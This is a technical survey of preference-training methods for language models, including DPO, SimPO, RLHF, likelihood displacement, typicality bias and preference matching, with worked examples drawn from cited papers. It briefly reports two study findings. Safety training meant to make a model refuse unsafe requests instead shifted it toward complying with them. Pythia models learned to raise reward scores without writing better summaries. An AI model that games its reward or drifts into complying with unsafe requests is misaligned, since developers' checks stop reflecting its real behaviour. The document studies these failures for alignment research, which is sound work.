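*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines *likelihood displacement* as a decrease in the average log-probability of the preferred responses even as training reduces the loss. The paper calls the displacement benign if the probability moves to responses as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

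Training can correctly lower the probability of a preferred response. Suppose the reference policy had generated A, B and C with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The optimum at β = 1 would lower B from 0.30 to 0.22, although people prefer B to C, because most of the probability should go to A. Developers who train on pairs of mediocre responses should expect some of the preferred responses to become less likely.

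Razin and colleagues ran much simpler experiments, to which that explanation doesn't apply. In each run, they gave a model a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement and called for a one-token answer. They first trained the model to give the preferred answer, then applied DPO with one preferred and one rejected token. The table gives the preferred token's probability before DPO and after its largest fall, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

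| Model | Preferred over rejected | Before | After | Opposite or different answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 | 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 | 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 | 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 | 0.03 | none of note |

In the last row, the displacement was benign because the probability went mainly to variants such as "yes" in lower case. In the first three rows, some of it went to answers with a different or opposite meaning. Earlier explanations for displacement were limited model capacity, conflicts between many training examples, or the preliminary training. None of these factors is necessary, because these runs used one training example with one-token answers, and the effect also appeared without the preliminary training.

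The way a language model scores tokens explains this. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the *hidden embedding*, and has another list for each token in its vocabulary. A token's score is the inner product of its list and the hidden embedding, calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. For a one-token answer, DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's list.

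Suppose that "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (3, −1) and "Yes" is (−2, 1), where the first number might represent negation and the second mildness. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction (2, 1) − (3, −1), which is (−1, 2). One step in that direction changes the score of "No" by 0, "Never" by −5 and "Yes" by +4. The gap between "No" and "Never" grows by 5, so the loss falls. But if the model started with probabilities of 0.85 for "No", 0.05 for "Never" and 0.10 for "Yes", it ends with about 0.13 for "No" and 0.87 for "Yes". This happens because the subtraction mostly cancels the negation that "No" and "Never" share, leaving a direction that favours "Yes".

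For longer answers, Razin and colleagues show that displacement is worse when the model's hidden embeddings for the two responses are similar. Their CHES score measures this similarity and identifies the training pairs most responsible for displacement. The other similarity measures they tried did not identify these pairs accurately.

When the researchers used preference training to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on one benchmark dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented the drop more effectively than adding a loss term that rewards generating the preferred response. These models had at most eight billion parameters, but the result shows that developers need to measure what a model generates, because the loss can fall even as the model learns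 the opposite of the behaviour they want.

### Length

Every additional token multiplies a response's probability by a number below one, so longer responses tend to be less likely. Suppose a model trained only on long sentences gives each token of a typical 40-token sentence a probability of 0.2. A 15-token sentence is unlike its training data, so each of its tokens gets only 0.05. The long sentence then has a probability of about 10⁻²⁸ and the short one about 3 × 10⁻²⁰. The short sentence is nearly 300 million times as likely, but the model still generates almost only long sentences because there are so many more possible long sentences than short ones.

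This is why, in the experiment by Dumoulin and colleagues, the simulated annotator that favored long sentences chose short ones 97% of the time until the researchers adjusted for length. They argue that no real annotator would prefer short sentences just because fewer of them are possible. In real data sets, people slightly prefer longer responses.

Their adjustment, a length-normalised Luce rule, takes the |y|-th root of the probability of a response of |y| tokens before comparing responses. This gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The two sentences above would then have weights of 0.2 and 0.05, so the annotator would choose the long one 80% of the time. For a model trained on sentences of many lengths, normalisation reduced the chance of choosing a short sentence over a long one from 99% to 36%.

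Their Theorem 2 covers the normalised rule, with f(y) = 1/|y| and g(y) = 0, so training can recover p* exactly if annotators and the model both follow that rule.

Length-normalised probabilities don't measure how often a model generates a response. They don't add up to one, and Chen and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to sample from them. They can also rise when the generation probability falls. If a response has ten tokens with a probability of 0.2 each, adding ten predictable tokens with a probability of 0.9 each raises the geometric mean from 0.2 to 0.42, but the longer response is only about a third as likely as the original.

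### Wording

An idea's generation probability is split among its paraphrases, as in the earlier example of one opinion with a single wording and another with 99. Comparing individual texts can therefore favour an idea that the model expresses less often, and adjusting for length doesn't fix this if all the wordings are equally long. In a fitted preference distribution, by contrast, duplicates inflate the idea's total share.

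Familiar phrasing can also raise a response's probability. *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "pros and cons" and "cons and pros". A model is likely to give the first phrase a higher probability because it is more common in the training data. The two phrases mean the same thing, so a preference for one meaning over the other can't explain the difference.

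One remedy is to present the responses as a multiple-choice question and measure the probability that the model picks each letter. Each response then corresponds to a single token such as "A" or "B", so its length and phrasing no longer directly affect the probability. This probability is closer to a judgement of quality than a generation probability is, but it still comes from the model, and only a comparison with people's choices could show whether it matches their preferences.

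### Average log-probability as a reward

Despite these problems, some methods deliberately use generation probabilities as rewards. The best-known is SimPO, the method that Meng and colleagues proposed. It replaces DPO's log-ratio with the average log-probability of the response's tokens:

r(x,y) = (β/|y|) × log π(y|x)

Developers put this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and add a margin, γ. The formula then gives the two responses equal odds only when the preferred response's reward exceeds the rejected one's by γ. *MDPO* (2025), which adapts the method to mathematical reasoning, describes SimPO as one of the most popular forms of preference training.

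The main argument for SimPO is that it trains the quantity that matters during generation. DPO can achieve a low loss through the ratio even when the rejected response remains more likely than the preferred one, which Meng and colleagues found in almost half of the pairs they examined. With SimPO, raising a response's reward always raises its average log-probability. This removes the mismatch if generation chooses the text with the highest average log-probability, as some search methods roughly do. Ordinary sampling draws one token at a time without comparing averages, so the argument applies less well to it.

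SimPO also takes less time and memory because it needs no reference model during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the memory saving at 70 to 140 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters. Meng and colleagues measured smaller savings of about 20% in running time and 10% in memory. They add that a different implementation of DPO could match SimPO's memory use.

The benchmark results favoured SimPO. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 21.5%, compared with 15.1% for DPO, in one set-up based on Mistral 7B, and 44.7%, compared with 40.3%, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses, so these results are only indirect evidence of what people prefer. But votes from real users moved a SimPO-trained version of Gemma 2 9B from 36th to 25th place on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard.

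SimPO depends on dividing the log-probability by length. Without this step, the Mistral model's win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and it produced long, repetitive text. A long preferred response starts out with a lower summed log-probability, so training has to inflate the probabilities of long text to compensate. The rank correlation between average log-probability and length was 0.34 for SimPO, 0.82 for SimPO without the division, and 0.59 for DPO.

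Raising the margin γ steadily increased the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response had the higher average log-probability, but the win rate rose at first and then fell. As in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the model eventually ranked more pairs correctly without writing better responses.

### Dropping the reference policy

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) gives SimPO a theoretical basis. It replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability. The optimal policy is then proportional to exp(r(x,y)/α), where α is the coefficient on the bonus, and contains no reference policy. Solving for the reward gives α log π(y|x) plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

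Under this objective, a higher generation probability would mean that people prefer the response. In the three-response example, the optimal probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at α = 1, and 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 at α = 0.5. The proportions depend on α, but the order always matches people's preferences.

SimPO itself doesn't have this property, because its length adjustment and margin don't follow from the derivation. Çağatan and Akgün describe both as practical additions. At SimPO's optimum, the average log-probabilities per token rank responses in the order people prefer them, but the generation probabilities also depend on length. Suppose people like two responses equally, and one has 10 tokens and the other 20. SimPO gives them the same average log-probability, so the probability of the longer one is the square of the shorter one's. If these were the only two possible responses, the model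 would generate the shorter one 62% of the time and the longer one 38%.

Çağatan and Akgün also tested the entropy bonus in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the policy generates new responses throughout training and a reward model scores them. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to write summaries. At a learning rate that worked well with the KL penalty, all three soon learned to raise their reward scores without writing better summaries. Lower learning rates helped the smallest and largest models, but the middle one still did worse than before reinforcement learning. The smallest model improved about as much without the entropy bonus.

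The researchers suggest that SimPO avoids this failure because it trains on a fixed set of responses and has a target margin, which together partly replace the reference policy. They ran each configuration only once, so some of the differences between model sizes may be due to chance. But the result fits Meng and colleagues' own warning that SimPO could, in principle, reach a low loss while the model's text gets worse. Meng and colleagues prevented this by using small learning rates and varied training data, and their models stayed fairly close to the reference policy without an explicit penalty.

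### A teacher's probabilities as preferences

Gu and colleagues transfer preferences from a large "teacher" model to a small "student". The student generates several responses, both models score each one by its average log-probability, and the student is trained to match the teacher's distribution over possible rankings. This distribution carries more information than a label that only identifies the preferred response, because it also reflects how much higher the teacher scores one response than another.

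Their justification assumes that the model already acts optimally for some hidden reward. They work out what each token's reward would have to be and add these up. Most terms cancel, leaving the log-probability of the response plus a constant. They then divide by length, as in SimPO. The derivation is valid, but it only identifies a reward that would make the model's existing behaviour optimal. The same calculation would work for a model trained on random web pages, whose log-probabilities nobody would take as a record of what readers prefer.

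The method nevertheless works well on benchmarks. A Gemma 2 student with two billion parameters improved its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 39.5% to 49.6%, compared with 44.9% for SimPO and 43.8% for DPO. The teacher was already instruction-tuned, so its probabilities probably contained useful information about good answers. The rewards also included the multiple-choice correction, so these results don't show that average log-probability alone would do as well.

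### The trade-off between reward and prior probability

The relationship is also confusing because probability and quality can be positively correlated across individual texts but negatively correlated across collections of texts. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*. They measured a response's probability under the model before preference training, which they call the *prior*, and its quality with a reward model.

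The formula for the optimal policy implies that

log π_β(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x,y)/β − log Z_β(x)

In a large collection of responses from the policy, the average of the left side is close to a fixed value, the negative of the policy's entropy. If we ignore differences between prompts, the two averages on the right must add up to roughly a constant, so a collection with a higher average reward must have a lower average log-probability under the prior.

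Tan and colleagues tested this with a version of Llama 2 7B trained by RLHF. They generated two responses to each of 1,000 prompts under 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature, for 50,000 texts in all. They then built collections of 200,000 texts by repeatedly redrawing from the 2,000 texts for each combination.

Across collections of texts, the correlation between average reward and average log-probability under the prior was −0.93. Higher temperatures gave less probable text with higher rewards. At a temperature of 1, methods that cut off unlikely tokens gave more probable text with lower rewards than plain sampling did. Across individual texts, however, the rank correlation was 0.38.

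This reversal is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a relationship changes direction when data are grouped. Suppose one setting produces two texts with log-probabilities of −20 and −100 and rewards of 3 and 0. Another produces two texts with log-probabilities of −30 and −110 and rewards of 3.2 and 0.2. Across the four texts, the two more probable ones have much higher rewards than the other two. But the second setting has a lower average log-probability (−70 versus −60) and a higher average reward (1.7 versus 1.5).

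The correlation of −0.93 mostly reflects differences between the 25 settings, because collections this large from the same setting have almost identical averages. It is therefore better evidence about how to choose a temperature than about which of two responses people would prefer. The positive correlation of 0.38 doesn't settle the question of preference between two responses either, because it is calculated across texts from 1,000 prompts, whereas annotators compare responses to the same prompt. A reward model's scores for different prompts may not be on the same scale.

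## How does what the model generates shape the preferences that are measured?

Annotators can only compare the responses developers show them, and in RLHF those responses usually come from a language model. The model's generation distribution therefore affects the estimate of people's preferences as well as the text users see. Annotators may also favour text because it sounds familiar, or judge a response partly by what they think the model can do.

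### The comparison-sampling distribution

The *comparison-sampling distribution* gives the probability that annotators see each pair of responses. It is separate from both p* and π, although developers often draw both responses in a pair from the model they are training. In the original three-response example, the reference policy generates A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If developers draw both responses from this policy and discard identical pairs, 67% of the remaining pairs are B against C, 22% are A against C and 11% are A against B. A, the response that most people rate best, therefore appears in only a third of the comparisons.

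If people follow the Luce rule, this imbalance does no harm with enough data, because one set of scores predicts every pair correctly, however often each pair appears. When no set of scores fits every pair, the best fit tends to be less accurate on the pairs that appear less often.

### How the choice of pairs can decide the winner

Take three new responses, again called A, B and C. People choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 60% of the time. These choices break the Luce rule. The odds of A over B and of B over C are both 9 to 1, so the rule requires odds of 81 to 1 for A over C, or about 99%.

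Suppose annotators compare only A with B and B with C. The fitted weights for A, B and C are 81, 9 and 1, so A gets 81/91, or 89%, of the fitted preference distribution. If they instead compare only A with C and B with C, the weights are 1.5, 9 and 1, and B gets 9/11.5, or 78%.

| Pairs that annotators compare | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| A–C and B–C | 13% | 78% | 9% |
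| A–B and A–C | 56% | 6% | 38% |
| All three, equally often | 59% | 28% | 13% |

In the first three rows, the fitted model predicts both of its training comparisons perfectly, so testing it on more labels for the same pairs would not reveal any error. Yet in the second row, the model rates B far above A, even though nine in ten people would choose A in a direct comparison.

These figures couldn't come from a population in which everyone has a fixed ranking, because if 90% of people rank A above B and 90% rank B above C, at least 80% must rank A above C. They could arise if some pairs are harder to judge than others. A might be a clearer version of B, and B a more accurate version of C, while A and C differ in so many ways that many people guess.

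Annotators with fixed rankings can cause the same problem if their rankings differ. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that amounts to three people who rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each response is one person's favourite, so p* gives each a third. But if annotators compare only A with B and B with C, the fitted shares are 57% for A, 29% for B and 14% for C. Leaving out a different pair would put a different response on top.

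### Why the fitted rewards depend on the sample

Munos and colleagues prove that this dependence is unavoidable whenever the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit people's choices exactly. They show that if developers draw both responses from the same policy, the best-fitting reward model correctly predicts each response's average win rate against that policy, even if it gets individual pairs wrong.

In the last row of the table, for example, the fitted model predicts that A beats B 68% of the time and C 82% of the time. The true figures are 90% and 60%, but both pairs average 75%. The Borda count described earlier is this average when all opponents are equally common.

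Suppose the policy changes so that A is compared with B four times as often as with C. A's true average win rate rises to 84%, but the old scores predict 71%. The old scores can't be the best fit to the new data, because the best fit would match this average. The same argument applies to any pair that the model predicts wrongly. Making one of the two responses more common gives the error more weight, so the scores have to change.

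Munos and colleagues halve the probability of every response except one in their proof. Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024) extend the proof to reductions by any fraction in an appendix to *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*. Even a slight shift in what the model generates therefore changes the best-fitting rewards, though perhaps only slightly.

Nath and colleagues also give an example in which one response beats a baseline answer 90% of the time and another beats it 67% of the time, yet people split evenly between the two. If annotators only compare each response with the baseline, the first response's fitted share is 4.5 times the second's. If they instead compare the first response with both the baseline and the second response, the two responses get equal shares.

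Nath and colleagues report that about 17% of the pairs in UltraFeedback have equal scores, and they argue that Bradley-Terry models can't capture such near-ties. But a Bradley-Terry model can fit a tie on its own exactly by giving both responses the same reward. The difficulty arises only when a tie conflicts with other comparisons, and the 17% figure doesn't show how often that happens.

### Pairwise preference models

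Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a *pairwise preference model*, which takes two responses and predicts how likely people are to choose one over the other. For the responses in the table, it could learn 90%, 90% and 60% without reconciling them. Its best prediction for a pair is the true choice probability, however often that pair appears in the data.

This independence holds only in the ideal case. As Munos and colleagues acknowledge, a model with limited data or flexibility will be more accurate on the kinds of responses that are most common in its training data. If annotators never compare A with C, the model's prediction for that pair depends entirely on how it generalises from other pairs.

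A pairwise preference model also doesn't give each response a single score, so developers can't calculate p* and need another way to choose a policy. Munos and colleagues use the *Nash equilibrium*, which is equivalent to the maximal lottery described earlier. For the responses in the table, this policy always generates A. In the example of three people with different rankings, it generates each response a third of the time.

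They tested the approach on text summarisation, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. Their best version beat an RLHF baseline in about 60% of comparisons. They meant this to illustrate the method and warn that the comparison isn't fair, because the two approaches used different learned models and the researchers hadn't tuned each method's settings.

### Collecting fresh comparisons

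Training changes what the model generates, so a reward model fitted to the old responses may not suit the new ones. The earlier example had three responses with pairwise probabilities of 90%, 90% and 60%. Suppose the model generates one of them 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, and developers draw both responses in every pair from the model.

| Response generated 80% of the time | Fitted share of A | Fitted share of B | Fitted share of C |
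|---|---|---|---|
| C | 27% | 61% | 13% |
| B | 83% | 14% | 2% |
| A | 59% | 12% | 28% |

A model that starts out generating mostly C produces data that favour B. If we ignore the KL penalty, training then moves the model towards B. It stays there unless new comparisons are collected, because the old reward model scores B above A. That ranking is wrong because annotators had hardly ever compared A with B. A ranks highest once new comparisons are included, and it still does after the model has moved to A.

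Collecting fresh comparisons doesn't always lead to a stable answer. With the three people whose rankings form a loop, a model that mostly generates B would produce data that favour A. If the model moved to A, new data would favour C, and if it then moved to C, new data would favour B, where it started.

Munos and colleagues argue that developers must completely relearn a reward model after each round, whereas they can keep a pairwise preference model and add new data to it. This is an advantage when people's choices don't fit a single set of scores. But a preference model still needs fresh comparisons when training leads the policy to generate responses that annotators have rarely or never seen.

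### Typicality bias

Neither kind of model can correct for a bias in the choices themselves. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that annotators favour familiar text, a tendency they call *typicality bias*. They cite psychological research suggesting that people tend to like what they have seen before and to think better of text that is easy to process.

They represent the bias by adding a term to the reward:

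r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + a noise term for the prompt

Here r_true is the response's real usefulness, and α measures the strength of the bias. The reference policy stands in for familiarity, since it tends to give common phrasing a higher probability. Substituting this reward into the formula for the RLHF optimum gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x,y)/β)

When α is positive, the exponent on π_ref is above 1, so responses that the reference policy already favours become more dominant. Under the Luce rule, p* is proportional to π_ref^α × exp(r_true). Even a perfect estimate of p* would include this bias, because p* describes what people choose rather than what would serve them best.

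Suppose three short answers are equally useful and the reference policy generates them with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Without typicality bias, RLHF leaves these probabilities unchanged at any β. If α is 0.57, the probability of the most common answer rises to 0.72 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1. The objective itself can cause mode collapse by exaggerating differences in reward, and typicality bias creates such differences between equally useful answers.

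### How strong is the bias?

*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α using HelpSteer, a data set in which people rate each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The paper takes 6,874 pairs of responses that share a prompt and have equal correctness ratings, then tests whether the more probable response tends to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α is 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with probabilities from GLM 4.5 Base, each with a margin of 0.07.

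This is good evidence that raters favour text to which base models assign high probability, but some of the effect may not be bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organisation, and the better-written one may also be more probable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), a paper on language models as judges, notes that improbable text is often defective and cites evidence that quality falls at both very low and very high likelihoods.

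The measured α is also hard to apply to long responses. The researchers measured log-likelihood per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. If annotators respond to average familiarity per token, the exponent on π_ref becomes 1 + α/(β × length). With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7 for a one-token answer but only 1.03 for a 200-token answer. The measured bias could therefore explain severe collapse in very short answers much more easily than in essays.

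Not all models collapse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that outputs can be more varied than the target distribution, depending on the model and data set. The paper attributes part of the loss of variety after preference training to typicality bias, and notes that collecting more preference data wouldn't remove it.

Replacing human annotators with language models may not stop the generated text from influencing the measured preferences. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites research suggesting that model judges favour text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. The paper finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely increases the model's preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge.

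### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues' remedy changes the prompt and requires no further training. A user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. In their illustration, five separate requests for one joke produce the same pun about a mugged coffee, while a single request for five jokes with probabilities produces five different ones. They argue that the most typical reply to a request for five jokes is a varied set, so a model that favours typical replies will still produce variety.

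The probabilities in the reply are numbers that the model writes as text. They aren't the generation probabilities π(y|x) and needn't agree with them.

The researchers measured diversity by how much the responses to a prompt differed in meaning, on a scale where 100 is the most diverse. The table gives averages across the models they tested.

| Task | One response per request | List of five | List of five with probabilities |
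|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Asking for a list accounts for most of the improvement, including nearly 90% of it for jokes, and asking for probabilities as well adds a smaller gain. Human raters found the same pattern for jokes. Their average diversity ratings, out of 4, were 1.83 with neither request, 2.93 with a list, and 3.01 with a list and probabilities. For stories, the ratings were 2.74, 2.76 and 3.06, so nearly all of the gain came from asking for probabilities.

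Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. The poems were similar in quality to those from the other prompting methods. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the quality, and if it favors predictable text as other judges do, it may have underrated unusual writing.

Later results on whether asking for probabilities helps are mixed. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a prompt that asks for all the answers to a question. When GPT-4o gave 100 answers to simple questions, its coverage score was 92.8% with the plain prompt and 87.2% when the prompt also asked for probabilities. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the scores were 92.4% with the plain prompt and 93.8% with probabilities. The paper concludes that verbalized sampling did about as well as the plain prompt, or worse.

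The success of these prompts shows that preference-trained models can still produce varied responses. But asking for several different answers would probably help whatever caused the loss of variety, so the prompts' success doesn't show that typicality bias was the cause.

### What annotators believe about the model

In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's preferences depend on how capable they think a system is. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. Someone who trusts the car may prefer the short road, while someone who expects it to make mistakes may prefer the long one, even if both want the car to arrive quickly and safely.

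In one study of simulated driving, one group of participants first watched a video of a car obeying traffic laws and overtaking safely, another watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and the other more cautious.

The researchers recruited 259 people, of whom 146 passed the attention checks, and randomly removed eight of those to leave 46 in each group. They analysed only the answers participants gave with extremely high confidence, and averaged these for each person.

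People who had seen the crash chose cautious driving more often than people who had seen the safe video (p = 0.015). The researchers call the effect small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. This means that if we picked one person at random from each group, the chance that the person who had seen the crash was the more cautious would be 31 percentage points higher than the chance that the other person was. Neither group differed significantly from the control group (p = 0.229 for the crash video and p = 0.847 for the safe one).

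The study is therefore reasonable evidence that strongly contrasting demonstrations can make people's preferences diverge, but weaker evidence that ordinary annotators' beliefs distort their labels. The crash video may have made safety seem more important without changing what people expected from this car. Participants who saw the crash did describe the car's abilities less favourably, which supports the researchers' explanation but doesn't rule out this alternative.

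Dandekar and colleagues also simulated how annotators' wrong beliefs about an agent affect its training. The agent crossed a grid with a goal and two cliffs, and a set error rate determined how often it moved at random. Simulated annotators preferred routes that would suit an agent with the error rate they assumed. When the agent made no random moves, its average return was 7.9 if annotators assumed this and 3.5 if they assumed it moved randomly half the time. When it did move randomly half the time, its average return was −7.4 if annotators assumed this and −8.5 if they assumed no random moves. Correct beliefs worked best at three of the four error rates, but at an error rate of 10%, the agent did better when annotators assumed it made no random moves.

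None of these experiments involved language. Annotators' beliefs about the model's ability probably matter less for a finished answer to a single question, because the annotator doesn't have to predict what the model will do next. They could matter more for partly completed tasks, such as a plan or code that the model has to continue. DPO's alternative interpretation would require annotators to know how often the reference policy generates each response, and the results don't show that they do.

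Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling annotators about a system's limitations, or alternating training with new rounds of labelling in which annotators see how the current policy behaves. If this changes annotators' choices, the pairwise preference probabilities will change between rounds. Developers who add new comparisons to an existing pairwise preference model would then combine judgements about what an older policy could do with judgements about the current one.

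## Should a policy generate responses in proportion to how often people prefer them?

Generating responses in proportion to how often people prefer them makes the most sense for questions of taste or opinion, when users can see several replies or when someone wants the outputs to represent a population. It makes little sense for questions with one right answer. If each user sees only one reply, giving everyone the most popular response pleases more people than generating responses in proportion to preferences.

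Xiao and colleagues call a policy *preference matching* if it generates each response with its probability under p*, which comes from the reward model's scores. In the three-response example, a matching policy would generate A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%.

### The case for matching

The main argument for matching the proportions of people's preferences is that it preserves minority tastes. The usual RLHF optimum raises those preferences to the power 1/β, which is the 10th or 100th power according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025).

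The same paper describes several practical problems. Someone who barely prefers one synonym to another would expect to see both, but a model trained this way may almost always choose the same one. When a hard problem takes several attempts, a model with concentrated outputs may keep repeating one failed approach. Such models also tend to be confident whether or not they are right.

Matching would also let people learn about a population's preferences by sampling the model. A restaurant chain could ask a matching model the same question 1,000 times and estimate demand for each dish from the answers. A model that always names the most popular dish gives the same answer whether 51% or 99% of customers want it. However, the chain could learn the split more easily from a single reply that states the percentages, and a model could give that reply without matching p* in its other outputs. The argument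 for matching is stronger for uses that need many separate samples, such as simulating a survey.

### How an entropy bonus leads to p*

Xiao and colleagues obtain a matching policy by replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus that has a coefficient of exactly one:

maximise the average of [r(x,y) − log π(y|x)] over responses drawn from π

The average of −log π(y|x) is the policy's entropy. Since r(x,y) equals log p*(y|x) + log Z(x), we can rewrite the objective as

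log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ p*)

Z(x) doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when π = p*. The best policy is therefore p*, and its formula contains no reference policy. The table below shows the scores of four policies for the three-response example.

| Policy | Probabilities of A, B, C | Average reward | Entropy | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference distribution, p* | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.58 | 1.03 | 1.61 |
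| Uniform | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.10 | 1.54 |
| Reference policy | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| Always A | 1, 0, 0 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |

The coefficient on the entropy bonus has to be one because any other value changes the proportions in which the policy generates responses. Ordinary maximum-entropy reinforcement learning uses the same kind of bonus, but developers tune its coefficient to improve performance.

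Xiao and colleagues also prove that no essentially different bonus would work. They start with an unknown function R(π) of a response's probability and ask which functions make p* the optimum. At an optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't raise the objective, so r + R(π) + πR′(π) must be the same for every response. At p*, r equals log π plus a constant. The derivative of πR(π) must therefore equal −log π plus a constant, and integrating gives

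R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

When we average over the policy's responses, the terms with C₁ and C₂ add the same amount for every policy, so only the entropy differs between policies. The usual KL penalty doesn't fit this form because it includes log π_ref, which varies between responses.

### Why unrestricted matching produced gibberish

When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B with this objective, it stopped writing natural text. Its *perplexity* was 2,344, which means that it was about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing evenly among 2,344 tokens. After standard RLHF, the perplexity was about 7.

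The objective favours gibberish because the vocabulary is so large. OPT-1.3B's vocabulary has 50,272 tokens, so choosing tokens uniformly at random gives an entropy bonus of log 50,272, or 10.8, per token, which is about 1,080 over 100 tokens. Text with a perplexity of 7 gets only about 195. To score as well as gibberish, natural text would need a reward nearly 890 units higher, but people already choose the higher-reward response 99.3% of the time when the gap is 5 units.

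The gibberish doesn't necessarily mean the training algorithm failed. Xiao and colleagues suggest that meaningless strings, which vastly outnumber meaningful ones, may dominate the p* implied by the reward model's scores. Llama-2-7B did much better, with a perplexity of 7.15 compared with 5.48 after standard RLHF. Meaningless strings also vastly outnumber meaningful ones with its vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so its training may have stopped well before the optimum.

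### Restricting the set of responses

To fix this problem, Xiao and colleagues apply the entropy bonus only to responses whose probability under the reference policy meets a threshold. For responses below the threshold, they use the ordinary KL penalty with a coefficient of one. The optimal policy's probability for a response is then proportional to exp(r) above the threshold and to π_ref × exp(r) below it. The π_ref factor strongly discourages gibberish, which has a tiny probability under the reference policy.

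Any two responses above the threshold appear in the same ratio as in p*, but the threshold can exclude a good response. In the three-response example, half of people rate A best, but the reference policy generates it only 10% of the time. With a threshold of 0.2, the optimum gives A a probability of 0.09, B 0.55 and C 0.36. B and C are still in the right ratio of 3 to 2, but the policy generates A much less often than people prefer it. With a threshold of 0.05, all three responses would qualify and the policy would match p*.

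Choosing a threshold is harder for real text because length affects probability so much. A sensible 200-token answer with a probability of 0.5 per token has a total probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰. A nonsense string of ten tokens, each with a probability of 10⁻⁵, has a total of 10⁻⁵⁰. Any threshold low enough to include the answer would also include the nonsense.

The experiments used thresholds between 0.1 and 0.5. Almost no long response has such a high probability, so the training presumably applied the threshold to each token separately. In that case, the reference policy's probability still has an effect at every token below the threshold, and the policy matches preferences exactly only among responses without such tokens. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their way of identifying natural text "appears somewhat arbitrary".

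### How closely the trained models matched

To measure matching, Xiao and colleagues generated two responses to each test prompt. They compared each response's share of the pair's combined probability under the policy with the probability, according to the reward model, that it would be preferred to the other. Their *preference matching divergence* is the average KL divergence between these two distributions, so a perfect match scores zero. The table shows the result for the best of the three thresholds they tried at each setting.

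| Model | β | Standard RLHF | Restricted matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 |

Restricted matching helped in every case, but the policies remained far from p*. A policy would have a divergence of 2.23 if it gave all of a pair's probability to a response that the reward model predicts 11% of people would choose. For a divergence of 1.57, that share would be 21%.

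The largest relative improvement, from 1.16 to 0.68, also used a different target. In these experiments, β divides the reward, so a β of 0.1 raises the reward model's preference odds to the 10th power. A 60–40 preference becomes 98–2, so a policy that generated the two responses at 60–40 would count as mismatched. Xiao and colleagues treat β as a correction for a reward model whose scores are on the wrong scale. If the scores are already on the right scale, the relevant results are those at β = 1.

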